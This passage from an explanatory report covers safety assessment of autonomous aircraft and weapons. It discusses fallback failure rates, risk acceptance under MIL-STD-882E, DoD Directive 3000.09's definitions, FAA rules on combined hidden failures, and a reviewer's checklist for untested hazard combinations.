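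The fallback can also fail, and false alarms can trigger it. Suppose it fails 2% of the time, while continuing fails 12% of the time in the combined state and 0.1% in normal conditions. If all failures do equal harm, using the fallback reduces risk only when at least 16% of its triggers are genuine. If false alarms make up a larger share of triggers than this allows, the aircraft would be safer ignoring them. The operator also has to count harm to other people, such as patients whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

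The best way to relax a strict limit is to get better evidence. If tests with a full link, stale information and a tight route showed that the aircraft failed in only 3% of encounters, the operator could replace the fallback with restrictions. A design change, such as the backup link considered earlier, could also help.

### What existing rules require

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) requires developers to assess the severity and probability of the accidents each hazard could cause, across all system modes. It does not require separate ratings for combinations of hazards. Task 205 calls for analysis of simultaneous events, common-cause failures and failures of safety devices, but it applies only if the contract includes it. If the contract names no tasks, the developer has to follow only the standard's definitions and general requirements, and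 can choose whether to analyse combinations.

The standard is clearer about who accepts the remaining risk. The appropriate authority must accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Programme managers can accept Low and Medium risks, while Serious and High risks go to more senior officials and also need a user representative's formal agreement. Each acceptance covers only a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. If later evidence shows that a risk is higher or lower than first assessed, the revised risk needs the appropriate authority's acceptance.

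Rating each combination in a separate row can make a risk look smaller than it is. The standard generally treats a probability below one in a million as "Improbable", which makes a catastrophic accident a Medium risk. Suppose a catastrophic accident has a probability of five in a million, making it at least a Serious risk. If the assessor splits that probability equally among ten combinations, each has a probability of 0.5 in a million and counts as Medium. A programme manager could then accept all ten without senior approval. The assessor should therefore add up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to the same accident before rating the risk.

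The standard also ranks safety measures by effectiveness. The first choice is eliminating the hazard, followed by changing the design, adding engineered features, providing warnings and, last, relying on procedures and training. A joint limit in the operator's manual is a procedure, but it becomes an engineered feature if the flight software enforces it.

The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which includes Change 1, remains the current edition. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that Change 1 addressed civilian harm and that a working group had since identified 62 gaps in the standard. MIL-STD-882F would replace it only if the department approved a revision. A document the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

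US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By this definition, a weapon that loses its communications link may continue towards a selected target, but it is acting autonomously if it then chooses a new one.

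The definition is harder to apply when information is also stale. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether they may search for the individual tanks. If the link has also failed, the operator cannot make a new selection. The directive calls for realistic testing, but tests would cover this case only if testers cut the link after the targets had moved. The developer still has to identify such combinations and plan tests for them.

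The directive may already have changed. A presidential memorandum, which NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* dates to June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended by late September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check for a newer version.

The department's 2025 guidance on testing AI-enabled systems is advisory, so a buyer who wants evidence about combinations of constraints should write the required tests into the contract.

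The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to analyse some combinations of failures. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, covers pairs of failures that could together cause a catastrophe, where either could remain undetected for more than one flight. Manufacturers must limit the likelihood of such a catastrophe. The FAA acknowledged that its previous rules could allow it to certify an aeroplane with a hidden failure that would be catastrophic if combined with another.

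The rule also requires manufacturers to include the necessary maintenance tasks in the aeroplane's mandatory limitations. Inspections matter because a hidden failure lasts until someone finds it. Suppose the delivery aircraft has a backup radio that fails without warning once in every 10,000 flight hours, and the main link is lost in 2% of encounters. If engineers check the backup every 200 flight hours, it is out of order 1% of the time. Both links are then unavailable in about 20 of every 100,000 encounters, assuming they fail independently. If engineers check the backup before every half-hour flight, the rate falls to 0.05 in 100,000.

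The rule applies to transport category aeroplanes, such as airliners, so the operator of a small delivery drone would be borrowing the principle. Its requirement for combinations concerns pairs of failures in the aircraft's systems, but a short deadline or outdated traffic information may occur without equipment failure, and a dangerous combination may need three conditions.

### A reviewer's checklist

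1. **Untested combinations.** The assessment names each combination that nobody has tested. The permission table forbids operation in these states or requires the fallback.
2. **Joint probabilities.** The assessor gives data or a shared cause for each important combination, or uses the frequency of its rarest condition as an upper limit. If the assessor multiplied separate frequencies, the report explains why the conditions are independent.
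3. **The fallback.** Testers start the fallback in the state that triggers it, with every degraded condition already present. They use enough runs to support the claimed failure rate, and include a test in which many systems need the fallback at once.
4. **Acceptance.** A named person with the authority to stop operations has seen the list of untested combinations and accepted the remaining risk in writing.
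5. **Field monitoring.** The operator records the state of every condition in every encounter, including those that end safely, and has set out in advance which results will reopen the assessment.

If the third item is missing, the operator should not launch when that state is likely to arise, because nobody knows whether the aircraft can get out of it safely. The other gaps may allow limited operation. For example, an operator with poor data on joint probabilities could keep to open routes until it has recorded enough flights.

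An operator can use a simple count to decide when to reopen the assessment. Suppose the assessment assumes that a lost link and a short deadline occur together in 1% of encounters, or about 10 in every 1,000. If that is right, the chance of 18 or more in 1,000 is only about 1.4%, so the operator could reopen the assessment at 18, even if none of those encounters ended in failure. The operator should also reopen it after a software update, a new route or a change in the number of aircraft per supervisor, since any of these can change how often the conditions coincide or whether the fallback still works.
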